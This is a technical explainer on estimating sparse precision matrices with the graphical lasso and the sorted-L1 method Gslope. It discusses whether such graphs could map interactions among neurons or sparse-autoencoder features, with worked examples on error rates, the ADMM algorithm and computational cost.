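# Sparse precision-matrix estimation with sorted L1 penalties as a map of interactions inside neural networks

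## Correlation, partial correlation and the parts of a neural network

A Gaussian graphical model represents how measured quantities depend on one another as a graph. Each quantity is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their quantities remain correlated after accounting for all the others. Researchers fit such models in neuroimaging, genetics and finance. A graph estimated from a limited sample may contain false edges, and *Sparse Graphical Modelling via the sorted ℓ1-Norm* (Riccobello, Bogdan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called Gslope to limit them. Gslope penalizes edges, with the heaviest penalty on the strongest candidate. When the data are numbers recorded inside an artificial neural network, the graph is a candidate map of which internal parts depend directly on which. How much one can infer from it depends on the statistics and on how the network computes.

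### What there is to record

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each new number is a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, plus a constant, passed through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list of numbers is the layer's activation vector. Each coordinate is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces an activation vector at each layer for each token. The data are therefore columns of activations, one column per neuron, with 10,000 numbers in each column if the model reads 10,000 tokens.

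Researchers who want to know how the parts of a network work together usually look for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit as a piece of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges represent the flow of information. Most searches for circuits start from one behaviour or one input. A dependency graph would cover a whole collection of inputs, and it needs only recordings of the network's activity. Plain correlations would help little, because every unit responds to the same input and a great many rise and fall together.

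Neurons are awkward nodes for such a graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, and its activation measures how strongly that property is present. A layer may hold more features than it has neurons, along directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, named this arrangement superposition.

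*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of superposition, in which three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active with strength 1, a readout along either of the other two directions gives −1/2, and a ReLU removes that interference. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as when none is active. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis about large language models. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it, because two features along perpendicular directions do not overlap, but both neurons still respond to both features if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

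To find features, researchers train a second and much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. From an activation vector x it computes feature activations f, and from these a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Standard training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the absolute feature activations and keeps most of them at zero. The dictionaries are large. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features on the smallest of three Qwen3 language models, with a target of 80 or 160 active features per token.

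Early SAEs on a small language model produced features with labels such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers", according to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. The usefulness of SAEs is disputed. In two large evaluations, they were worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept chosen in advance, and one evaluation also found them worse at steering a model towards such a concept. Peng and colleagues accept those results and argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody had specified. A dependency graph is closer to that use, since its nodes don't need names beforehand. However, SAE features are themselves estimates, so errors in the dictionary carry over to a graph built on its features.

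### Correlation with the rest removed

The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. For p variables, the covariances form a p × p matrix, Σ.

Correlation is a poor guide to direct dependence. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two genes whose activity is highly correlated only because a third gene regulates both. Partial correlation removes whatever the third gene contributes linearly to both. It is the correlation between the errors that remain after predicting each of the two variables, as well as a linear formula can, from all the variables outside the pair.

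One need not run a separate regression for every pair. The precision matrix Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, Θ = Σ⁻¹, and it holds all the partial correlations at once:

partial correlation of i and j = −Θ_ij / √(Θ_ii Θ_jj)

The diagonal entries are positive, so the partial correlation is zero exactly where Θ has a zero.

For jointly Gaussian variables, Θ_ij = 0 also means that x_i and x_j are conditionally independent: once the values of all the other variables are known, learning x_j adds no information about x_i. This follows from the Gaussian density, which for variables with mean zero is proportional to exp(−½ Σ_ij Θ_ij x_i x_j), where the sum runs over all pairs of indices. If Θ_ij = 0, no term contains both x_i and x_j, so the density splits into one factor without x_i and another without x_j. Conversely, conditional independence implies Θ_ij = 0. A Gaussian graphical model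 therefore has an edge wherever Θ has a nonzero off-diagonal entry, and a missing edge represents conditional independence. Without the Gaussian assumption, a zero rules out only a linear relation. For example, a variable that is symmetric around zero has no correlation with its own square, though it determines the square completely.

Suppose three variables A, B and C each have variance 1, where B is 0.6 times A plus independent noise, and C is 0.6 times B plus further independent noise. The correlation is then 0.6 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.36 between A and C.

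| | Σ: A | Σ: B | Σ: C | Θ: A | Θ: B | Θ: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.5625 | −0.9375 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.9375 | 2.125 | −0.9375 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | −0.9375 | 1.5625 |

A and C are correlated, but their entry in Θ is zero. Calculating by hand gives the same result. The best linear prediction from B is 0.6B for both A and C, and the errors A − 0.6B and C − 0.6B have covariance 0.36 − 0.36 − 0.36 + 0.36 = 0. The partial correlation between A and B is 0.9375 / √(1.5625 × 2.125), or about 0.51. The graph is the chain A–B–C.

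The edges in the chain have no direction, because Σ would be the same if the influence ran from C to A, or if B drove both A and C. The graph also depends on which variables one records. If B is left out, A and C are joined by an edge with a partial correlation of 0.36.

### Components and false edges

A and C have no edge between them, but a path through B connects them. A connected component is a set of variables joined to one another by paths and to nothing outside the set. In a Gaussian model, two variables in different components are independent, so their ordinary and partial correlations are both zero. Two variables in the same component can be strongly correlated without sharing an edge, which makes it harder to rule out a false edge between them.

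A second chain, D–E–F, independent of the first, brings the total to six variables and 15 pairs. Four pairs are true edges. Of the other 11, two (A–C and D–F) lie within a component and nine run between the components. If an estimate contains the four true edges and also C–D, one of its five edges is false, and that edge joins two unrelated groups. If the false edge were A–C instead, the share of false edges would be the same, but the groups would stay separate.

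Error rates describe how a procedure performs over repeated samples. Suppose a procedure finds exactly the four true edges in 90 samples out of 100 and adds one false edge in the other 10. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery, here 0.1. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, counted as zero when there are no discoveries, which here is 0.1 × 1/5, or 0.02. The two rates can differ much more in larger graphs. A procedure that always reports 100 edges, five of them false, has an FWER of 1 and an FDR of 0.05. Those rates may be acceptable for a rough map but too high for an argument that depends on one particular edge.

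Some control of this kind is necessary because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons. A hundred neurons make 4,950 pairs, and if there were no true edges, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce about 250 false ones on average. The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It uses a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of evidence at least as strong if the pair had no edge. For m pairs and a tolerated FDR of q, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, and declares an edge for that pair and all those before it. Mateos and colleagues caution that the guarantee assumes independent tests, and tests on the edges of one graph are rarely independent.

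### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

All of this assumes that Σ is known. In practice, we estimate it with the sample covariance matrix S, computed from n samples. After we subtract the mean, n samples can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. If we record 1,000 neurons on 500 inputs, the sample has zero variance in at least 501 independent directions. Inverting S would mean dividing by those zero variances, so S has no inverse.

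More inputs would help, and they are easier to collect for a neural network than more patients are for a medical study. But many pairs of features would still have little data. A dictionary of 65,000 features has about two billion pairs. If 80 of 16,000 features are active per token, the average feature is zero on 199 of every 200 tokens, so even a long recording contains few tokens on which a given pair is active together. An invertible S also does not directly give a graph. Banerjee, El Ghaoui and d'Aspremont (2007) point out in *Model Selection Through Sparse Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that S⁻¹ may have no zeros even if the true Θ has many. In a sample from the chain above, the entry of S⁻¹ for A and C would be close to zero but almost never exactly zero.

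The graphical lasso deals with both difficulties through one penalty. Among all positive definite matrices Θ, it selects the one that maximises

log det Θ − tr(SΘ) − λ Σ_{i≠j} |Θ_ij|

The first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood, up to constants, and measure how well Θ fits the data. The third penalises every off-diagonal entry in proportion to its absolute value, with the same weight λ. Because the absolute value has a corner at zero, the penalty sets many entries to exactly zero instead of just shrinking them. Banerjee and colleagues, whose version also penalises the diagonal, proved that the solution is unique and invertible for every positive λ, even with very few samples. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, made the computation fast by cycling through the variables and solving one penalised regression for each. Their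 program solved a problem with 1,000 variables in about a minute.

The graphical lasso's result depends heavily on λ, even when it is given the exact Σ of the three-variable chain, with no sampling error. At λ = 0.6 or above, all edges vanish. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the graph is correct. Between 0 and 0.2, a weak false edge appears between A and C, because the penalty shrinks the two true edges too much for them to account for the whole A-C correlation of 0.36. At λ = 0.1, that false edge has a partial correlation of about 0.013.

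Choosing λ by how well the model predicts new data does not necessarily produce a sensible graph either. When Friedman and colleagues tried this on measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells, cross-validation error was lowest with no penalty. Without a penalty, the graph would probably contain all 55 possible edges. Gslope instead uses multiple-testing rules to set its penalty weights according to a tolerated rate of false edges.

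### What may be wrong with an edge

Friedman and colleagues also compared their protein graphs with a causal network that biologists had fitted to the same kind of measurements. At one fairly typical penalty, the graph reproduced only about half of the causal network's edges and non-edges. The causal network is itself an estimate, so the comparison is not a clean test. But a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since there were 7,466 cells for only 11 proteins.

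An estimated graph may show an edge between two units of a neural network only because of sampling error, and that edge may disappear when the graph is estimated again from a fresh batch of inputs. Controlling the FWER or FDR limits such false edges.

If the edge does survive and the true Θ has a nonzero entry there, the two units are dependent given everything else recorded, provided the variables are Gaussian. Activations that are mostly zero are not Gaussian. Two units that each depend nonlinearly on a third may keep a nonzero partial correlation even when they are independent given that third unit, because partial correlation removes only the linear part of the dependence. More data will make the estimate of such an edge more certain but will not remove the edge.

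Here, a "direct interaction" means that one unit affects another in the network's computation without the effect passing through any other recorded unit. Even a real conditional dependence doesn't establish a direct interaction, because an unrecorded common cause can produce the same dependence. Neurons in a standard layer compute their values in parallel from earlier activations, so an edge between two of them cannot be a connection. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for single features, where being able to read a value from the activations is weaker evidence than changing it and seeing the behaviour change along the claimed pathway. For an edge, the corresponding evidence comes from the network's weights, or from an experiment that alters one unit and measures the other.

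## How Gslope estimates a graph

Gslope keeps the Gaussian likelihood of the graphical lasso and changes the penalty. Riccobello and colleagues first rescale every variable to variance 1, so that S is a correlation matrix. They then sort the m = p(p − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal of Θ by absolute value, write |θ|_(k) for the k-th largest, and choose the positive definite Θ that maximises

log det Θ − tr(SΘ) − Σ_{k=1}^{m} λ_k |θ|_(k),  where λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_m ≥ 0

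Each weight belongs to a rank, not to a particular pair of variables, so if the entry for one pair grows past the entry for another, the two pairs swap weights. If all the weights are equal, the ranking makes no difference and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty.

Three variables have only three pairs, so the penalty is easy to work out by hand. The table compares an ordinary L1 penalty of weight 0.2 with a sorted L1 penalty with weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

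| Entries of Θ | Ordinary L1 | Sorted L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.22 |
| 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.18 |

The absolute values add up to 0.9 in every row, so the ordinary penalty is the same throughout. The sorted penalty falls as the total spreads more evenly over the pairs.

The penalty counts each pair once, but tr(SΘ) contains every off-diagonal entry twice. With all weights equal to λ, the formula above therefore matches a graphical lasso of weight λ/2. *From Graphical Lasso to Atomic Norms* (Graczyk, Kołodziejek and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of 2 in front of the penalty to make the two agree. Riccobello and colleagues leave the factor out of their printed objective, but their proofs fit the version with it. The estimates below include this factor.

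Penalizing strong entries more heavily can create false edges as well as remove them. Given the exact Σ of the chain A–B–C, the graphical lasso finds the right graph at a weight of 0.2. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which have the same average, Gslope adds a false edge between A and C with a partial correlation of 0.16. It also shrinks the partial correlation of each true edge from its true value of 0.51 to 0.29. The two larger weights fall on the true edges, which then explain less of the correlation between A and C, and the smallest weight is too small to suppress the rest. These weights fall more steeply than a multiple-testing rule would set for three pairs, so the example exaggerates the effect.

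### SLOPE and GOWL

The sorted penalty comes from linear regression. The lasso, the regression method behind the graphical lasso, minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. It tends to keep only one of two highly correlated predictors, chosen more or less at random. In 2015, Bogdan, van den Berg and colleagues published SLOPE, which uses the sorted penalty instead. SLOPE tends to keep both predictors and can give them exactly equal coefficients. If the predictors are orthogonal, suitable weights also control the false discovery rate among the selected predictors at a chosen level. Lee, Sobczyk and Bogdan used SLOPE for graphs in 2019 by regressing each variable on all the others, whereas Gslope applies the penalty once to the whole matrix.

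Before Gslope, *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models with Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Regularization* (Mazza-Anthony, Mazoure and Coates, 2019) applied the sorted L1 penalty to one triangle of Θ. Its estimator, GOWL, differs from Gslope mainly in its weights, which fall linearly: λ_k = a + b(m − k). The constant a controls how sparse the graph is, and b controls how strongly edges group together. Mazza-Anthony and colleagues chose both by cross-validation in their simulations, so the weights are not tied to a tolerated rate of false edges.

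GOWL groups edges, not variables. Mazza-Anthony and colleagues give the example of three mining companies, each focused on a different metal. One might expect the link between a company's share price and the price of its metal to be about equally strong for all three. An estimator that can set the three corresponding precision-matrix entries equal then only has to estimate one value instead of three.

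### The algorithm

Riccobello and colleagues compute the estimate with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general method for minimising a sum of two convex functions. It keeps two copies of the precision matrix: Θ for the likelihood and Y for the penalty. A third matrix, Z, accumulates the difference between them, and a constant ρ > 0 sets how strongly the method pulls them together. Each iteration has four steps:

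1. Compute M = Y − Z − S/ρ and its eigendecomposition M = QHQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the eigenvectors and the diagonal of H holds the eigenvalues h_i.
2. Replace each h_i with d_i = ½(h_i + √(h_i² + 4/ρ)), and set Θ = QDQᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of the d_i.
3. Set Y to the matrix that minimises the penalty plus ρ/2 times the squared distance from Θ + Z. This is the proximal step.
4. Add Θ − Y to Z.

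The formula in step 2 comes from setting a gradient to zero. For fixed Y and Z, the best Θ satisfies −Θ⁻¹ + ρΘ − ρM = 0. The solution has the same eigenvectors as M, so each eigenvalue h of M gives a quadratic, d² − hd − 1/ρ = 0, whose positive root d_i is the matching eigenvalue of Θ. Because every d_i is positive, Θ is positive definite at every iteration, even if M is not. For example, with ρ = 1, eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5 in M become 2 and 0.5 in Θ.

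The proximal step does not change the diagonal. It sorts the off-diagonal entries by absolute value and subtracts λ_k/ρ from the k-th largest. If the subtraction puts neighbouring values out of order, the step replaces them with their average. It then sets negative values to zero and restores the original signs and positions. For example, if ρ = 1, the weights are again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the sorted values are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.08, subtraction gives 0.70, 0.75 and −0.02. The first two are out of order, so both become 0.725, and the third becomes 0. An ordinary L1 penalty of weight 0.2 would give 0.80, 0.75 and 0, which keeps the original difference between the first two.

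In step 4, Riccobello and colleagues print ρ(Θ − Y), but by their definition of Z the expression should be Θ − Y. The two are equal when ρ = 1. With any other value, an implementation should drop the factor ρ, because the convergence theorem the paper relies on assumes the version without it.

With that update, the objective converges to its optimal value. Until the two copies agree, Θ is positive definite but usually has no exact zeros, while Y has exact zeros and ties but may not be positive definite. The graph should therefore come from Y. Reading it from Θ requires a cutoff below which an entry counts as zero, and the number of edges then depends partly on that cutoff.

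### Edges of equal strength

The averaging in the proximal step follows from the shape of the penalty. For two entries a and b with weights λ_1 > λ_2,

λ_1 max(|a|, |b|) + λ_2 min(|a|, |b|) = ½(λ_1 + λ_2)(|a| + |b|) + ½(λ_1 − λ_2) · | |a| − |b| |

The first term on the right is an ordinary L1 penalty, which sets small entries to exactly zero. The second is an L1 penalty on the difference in strength between the two entries, so it sets small differences to exactly zero. The graphical lasso uses equal weights, so it has no second term.

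Two entries that are equal in the estimate may have different true values. Mazza-Anthony and colleagues prove a condition for ties in a version of GOWL that predicts one variable x_j at a time from the others. If two predictors of length 1 have correlation r and positive estimated coefficients, those coefficients are equal whenever √(2 − 2r) < b/‖x_j‖, where b is the smallest gap between consecutive weights. The condition does not involve the true coefficients. Two neurons with nearly the same activations could therefore get equal edges to a third neuron even if only one of them has a true edge to it.

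Equal off-diagonal entries of Θ can also give different partial correlations, because a partial correlation depends on the diagonal entries too. An entry of −0.9375 gives a partial correlation of 0.60 if both diagonal entries are 1.5625. If one of them is 2.125 instead, as for the edge A–B in the chain, the partial correlation is 0.51.

### Recovering the pattern

*Asymptotic Theory for Graphical SLOPE* (Hejný, Bonaccolto and colleagues, 2026) studies how the estimate behaves as the number of samples grows. It summarises the entries of Θ by a pattern, which records the zeros, the signs and the ranking of the absolute values, with equal ranks for ties. For example, the entries (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, −0.4, 0) have the pattern (2, 2, 1, 2, −1, 0). Anyone who knew this pattern would need to estimate only two numbers instead of six.

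Their main theorem keeps the number of variables p fixed, lets n grow, and shrinks the penalty in proportion to 1/√n. For fixed p, Gslope's own weights shrink at about that rate. Hejný and colleagues prove that the scaled error √n(Θ̂ − Θ_0), where Θ̂ is the estimate and Θ_0 the true matrix, then converges in distribution to the random matrix U that minimises

½ uᵀCu − Wᵀu + Pen′(Θ_0; U)

Here u is U written as one long vector. The matrix C = ½(Σ ⊗ Σ), built from all products of two entries of Σ, describes the curvature of the likelihood. W is Gaussian noise, with covariance C if the data are Gaussian, and Pen′ is the rate at which the penalty changes from Θ_0 in the direction U. The theorem also states that the probability of the scaled error having a given pattern converges to the probability of U having it.

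Gslope can still miss the true pattern, even as the number of samples grows. In the example with six entries, the estimate has the right zeros and ties only if the error has the form (a, a, b, a, −b, 0). The limiting probability of such an error is below 1, because Gaussian noise is sometimes large enough to break a tie or turn a zero into an edge. The theorem can be used to calculate this probability, but it does not cover the case in which the number of variables grows with the number of samples, which Hejný and colleagues leave for future work.

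They also compare Gslope with the graphical lasso on two independent blocks of ten variables, in which every correlation within a block is 0.2. All 90 true edges have the same strength, and the other 100 entries are zero. They divide the error into a part consistent with the true pattern and a part inconsistent with it, and conclude that grouping can make the estimate substantially more accurate when many entries are equal. But this is close to the best case for Gslope, since a single number describes every edge. There is no obvious reason why training a neural network would make its edges equally strong, and where strengths differ, forcing them to be equal adds error.

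A larger simulation used 300 variables in three groups of 100, with 1,000 heavy-tailed observations. Of the four methods tested, Tslope, the variant of Gslope for heavy-tailed data, had the lowest median error, and the graphical lasso had the highest. Hejný and colleagues gave each method the penalty level that brought its estimate closest to the true Θ. These are therefore best-case results, because the true Θ is unknown with real data and the penalty can't be chosen this way.

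For problems with many variables, Graczyk and colleagues prove that a class of penalised estimators, which includes the sorted L1 penalty, recovers the exact pattern if the sample covariance matrix is close enough to Σ and Σ satisfies an irrepresentability condition. Roughly, this condition requires that shrinking the entries in the true pattern does not push too hard towards a false edge or a broken tie. The chain A–B–C violates it for the graphical lasso, which is why a false A–C edge appeared at every λ below 0.2, even with the exact Σ.

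The penalty level in their theorem depends on the true Σ and Θ, which are usually unknown, so a recording of activations alone isn't enough to check whether the guarantee applies.

### Accuracy in simulations

Riccobello and colleagues tested Gslope on simulated networks of 100 variables, with 250 or 50 samples. The true graphs were clustered or random, with two settings for the size of the off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal. The data came from a Gaussian distribution, a heavy-tailed t distribution, or a mixture of the two. They ran each of the 24 resulting set-ups 100 times.

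They scored the edges with F1. This is the number of true edges found, divided by that number plus half the number of mistakes (false edges and missed edges). An estimate that finds all four edges of the two chains A–B–C and D–E–F and adds one false edge scores 4/4.5, or 0.89. Like the share of false edges, F1 is the same whether the false edge is A–C, which lies within a chain, or C–D, which joins the two chains, so it doesn't show whether separate groups stay separate.

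They also measured the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the estimated and the true Θ. An estimate with exactly the right edges can still be far from the true Θ if the penalty has shrunk its entries too much. This distance matters most when the goal is to estimate the values in Θ. *Sparse graphical modelling for global minimum variance portfolio* (Riccobello, Bonaccolto and colleagues, 2025) presents Gslope for one such case, since the portfolio with the lowest variance depends only on Θ.

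With 250 samples and Gaussian data, Gslope and Tslope had better F1 scores than every other method, including the graphical lasso, in all the network settings. On the other distributions they were among the best, with Tslope ahead of Gslope. All methods did worse with 50 samples, especially those based on the lasso. With that sample size, Gslope only matched a graphical elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty, on clustered networks with Gaussian data. Gslope and Tslope also had the smallest Frobenius distances overall, though ROPE did about as well in one Gaussian set-up. Gslope's F1 scores were highest on networks whose variables fell into clearly distinct groups, as expected, since its penalty favours ties.

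The improvement in these results may come from Gslope's weaker penalty rather than from the sorting itself. Riccobello and colleagues set the graphical lasso's weight by a conservative rule for avoiding any false connection between components, and used a more permissive rule for Gslope. For 250 samples of variables with variance 1, the graphical lasso's weight is 0.284 for every pair, while Gslope's weights run from 0.275 down to 0.124. Gslope therefore penalised every pair less, which could by itself find more true edges and shrink them less. The comparison doesn't include a graphical lasso tuned to report the same number of edges, which would help to separate the two explanations.

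Riccobello and colleagues also estimated a network of 39 genes from 118 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. The graphical lasso left several genes with no edges, while ROPE and the elastic net gave graphs too dense to interpret easily. Gslope and Tslope gave graphs of intermediate density, and both grouped genes that earlier biological work had suggested were related, such as PPDS1 and PPDS2. Gslope found more edges than Tslope, including some that were hard to explain biologically. Gslope's graph was readable and plausibly dense, but we can't tell how many of its edges are correct because the true network is unknown.

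### The cost for 131,072 features

All these examples are tiny compared with a dictionary of SAE features. With 131,072 features, Θ has 1.7 × 10¹⁰ entries, so one dense matrix takes about 137 GB in double precision (8 bytes per entry). ADMM works with five matrices of this size (S, Θ, Y, Z and the eigenvectors), so a straightforward program would need nearly 700 GB.

Time is a worse problem, because the time an eigendecomposition takes grows with the cube of the number of variables. Here p³ is about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. If a decomposition takes 10p³ operations and the hardware performs 10¹³ per second, one iteration takes about 37 minutes and a thousand iterations take 26 days. Sorting 8.6 billion pairs in every iteration adds little by comparison. Computing S can also be fast, because most feature activations are zero. If 80 features are active on a token, that token contributes only 80², or 6,400,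 nonzero products.

The graphical lasso problem can be divided exactly. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, connect two variables whenever |S_ij| > λ and prove that the connected components of this graph are the same as those of the graphical lasso estimate, although the edges inside a component may differ. One can therefore find the components first and solve each separately. If 131,072 features split into 128 components of 1,024, the computation, which is cubic in the number of features, falls by a factor of 16,384, and the blocks of one matrix fit in about 1 GB. *Scalable Computation of Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization* (2015) extends the rule to another penalised estimator, with a threshold of αλ, where α is a second tuning constant.

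The rule carries over to Gslope only in part, because the weight on a pair depends on the other pairs. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.9, A and C have none, and the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the correlation between B and C is 0.25, Gslope connects them even though 0.25 is below the largest weight, because that weight applies to the stronger pair A–B. If it is 0.15 instead, Gslope leaves C isolated, even though 0.15 is above the smallest weight.

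Thresholding at the largest weight can therefore separate variables that Gslope would connect. Thresholding at the smallest weight is safe, because groups stay separate in the estimate if all correlations between them are below that weight, but it can miss a split. A finer rule, also safe, separates the groups if the k-th largest correlation between them is at most λ_{w+k} for every k, where w is the number of pairs inside the groups. This works because the pairs inside can take at most the w largest weights.

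Thresholding at the smallest weight is unlikely to help with a large dictionary. In the permissive weight sequence from the simulations, the smallest weight equals the cutoff for a single test at level α. At α = 0.05, even if all 131,072 features were independent and Gaussian, each would be linked to about 6,550 others by chance, and the features would almost certainly form one component. Even when thresholding does split the features into groups, the groups cannot be solved separately as they can with the graphical lasso. The eigendecomposition can run group by group, but the proximal step must rank the entries of all the groups together.

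A simpler option is to study fewer features. With 2,000 features, one matrix takes only 32 MB. However, each edge then represents dependence given only those 2,000 features, so discarding a feature can create a false edge between two others, as dropping B from the chain does.

Keeping every feature but ruling out edges between weakly correlated pairs is risky too. Suppose A, C and a noise term are independent with variance 1, and B is their sum. A and C are uncorrelated, so the screen would discard the true edge between them, even though their partial correlation given B is −0.5.

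ccGOWL, a version of GOWL, also avoids the large matrix problem by estimating Θ column by column. It runs a separate regression for each variable, with a sorted penalty on that regression's coefficients. The regressions can run in parallel, and none of them needs an eigendecomposition of a p × p matrix. However, the method can tie only edges that share a variable. The two regressions that estimate each pair can also give different values, and the assembled matrix need not be positive definite.

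In tests by Mazza-Anthony and colleagues, the column-by-column version had a lower mean squared error than GOWL in each of eight simulated settings with 15 or 25 variables. On 1,000 variables and 100 samples, it took 4.1 seconds, compared with 0.46 for the graphical lasso and 499 for GRAB, another method that looks for groups. But its running time rose more than thirteenfold between 500 and 1,000 variables, so these timings are a poor basis for predicting how long it would take on 131,072.

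## Which false edges the penalty controls

Riccobello and colleagues base Gslope's weights on tests of ordinary correlation. These weights limit false edges between uncorrelated variables, including any two variables in different components. They do much less to limit false edges inside a component, where two variables can be correlated without sharing an edge.

### Three sets of weights

If two Gaussian variables are uncorrelated and r is their correlation in n independent samples, the statistic t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A two-sided test at level a therefore declares a correlation when |r| exceeds

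c(a) = q / √(n − 2 + q²),

where q is the 1 − a/2 quantile of that distribution. With 250 samples, c(0.05) is 0.124, so the sample correlation of two unrelated variables is further than that from zero in one sample out of 20.

A graph on p variables has m = p(p − 1)/2 pairs to test. Three rules for multiple testing each give a sequence of weights, where α is the tolerated error rate and k is the rank:

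- Bonferroni: λ_k = c(α/m) for every k
- Holm: λ_k = c(α/(m + 1 − k))
- Benjamini–Hochberg: λ_k = c(αk/m)

The Bonferroni weights are all equal, so they give the graphical lasso. Banerjee and colleagues had earlier proposed a slightly larger weight for the graphical lasso. Their weight divides α among p² tests, although there are fewer than p²/2 pairs of variables. The table shows the three sequences for 100 variables, 250 samples and α = 0.05.

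| Rank k | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.207 |
| 2,475 | 0.275 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| 4,950 | 0.275 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

Holm's weights stay close to Bonferroni's until the last few ranks, while the Benjamini–Hochberg weights fall quickly. So in simulations by Riccobello and colleagues, Gslope with Holm weights found only slightly more true edges than the graphical lasso.

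Their printed formula for the Holm weights uses the quantile 1 − α/(m + 1 − k), which omits the factor of one half that a two-sided test needs and that their Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg formulas include. Without this factor, the first weight in the table would be 0.266 instead of 0.275, and every test would run at twice its intended level. The table includes the factor because their proof relies on the intended level.

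If a program leaves out the factor of 2 in front of the penalty, it halves every cutoff. The Bonferroni weight of 0.275 then acts like 0.1375, which a sample correlation between two unrelated variables exceeds about 3% of the time. Among 4,950 unrelated pairs, about 150 would exceed the cutoff, instead of the intended average of 0.05. Hejný and colleagues halve the likelihood instead of doubling the penalty, which gives the same cutoffs.

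### Why the tests concern ordinary correlation

Edges stand for partial correlations, but the penalty is set by a test of ordinary ones because of how the first edge enters the estimate. Suppose the estimate has no edges yet, so that Θ is the identity matrix. Changing the entry for one pair from zero to a small number ε changes the log-likelihood by about −2S_ij ε and adds a penalty of 2λ_1|ε|. Adding the edge therefore improves the penalized likelihood only if |S_ij| is greater than λ_1, and S_ij is the ordinary sample correlation.

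This makes no difference for two variables in different components, since their ordinary and partial correlations are both zero, but it can matter a lot within a component. In the chain A–B–C, a test with enough data will correctly detect the ordinary correlation of 0.36 between A and C, although they share no edge.

Collecting more data can weaken the protection against this edge. For the two separate chains A–B–C and D–E–F, with 15 pairs and α = 0.05, the Bonferroni weight is below 0.2 once there are more than about 215 samples. At such weights, the graphical lasso adds a false edge between A and C even when given the exact Σ. The weight shrinks as sampling noise shrinks, but the correlation of 0.36 between A and C is part of Σ and stays the same.

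### The component theorem

Write C_i for the true component that contains variable i, and Ĉ_i for the component that contains it in the estimate. Riccobello and colleagues prove that the graphical lasso with the Bonferroni weight satisfies

P(Ĉ_i ⊆ C_i for every i) ≥ 1 − α

The probability that the estimate joins any two true components is at most α. This bound controls the family-wise error rate (FWER) only for edges between components. The guarantee is one-sided because an estimate can split a true component, or have no edges at all, without violating it.

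They state the same bound for Gslope with the Holm weights, but under an extra assumption about how the test statistics depend on one another. The assumption comes from Hochberg's procedure. Both Holm's and Hochberg's procedures sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with α/m, α/(m − 1), ..., α. Holm's starts at the smallest p-value and rejects hypotheses until a p-value fails. Hochberg's finds the largest p-value that passes and rejects its hypothesis and all those before it.

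With three tests, α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the cutoffs are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's procedure rejects nothing, because the smallest p-value, 0.02, is above 0.0167. Hochberg's rejects all three hypotheses, because the largest, 0.04, is below 0.05. Holm's procedure controls the FWER however the tests depend on one another. Hochberg's requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a suitable sense, which roughly means that a large value of one statistic must not make large values of the others less likely.

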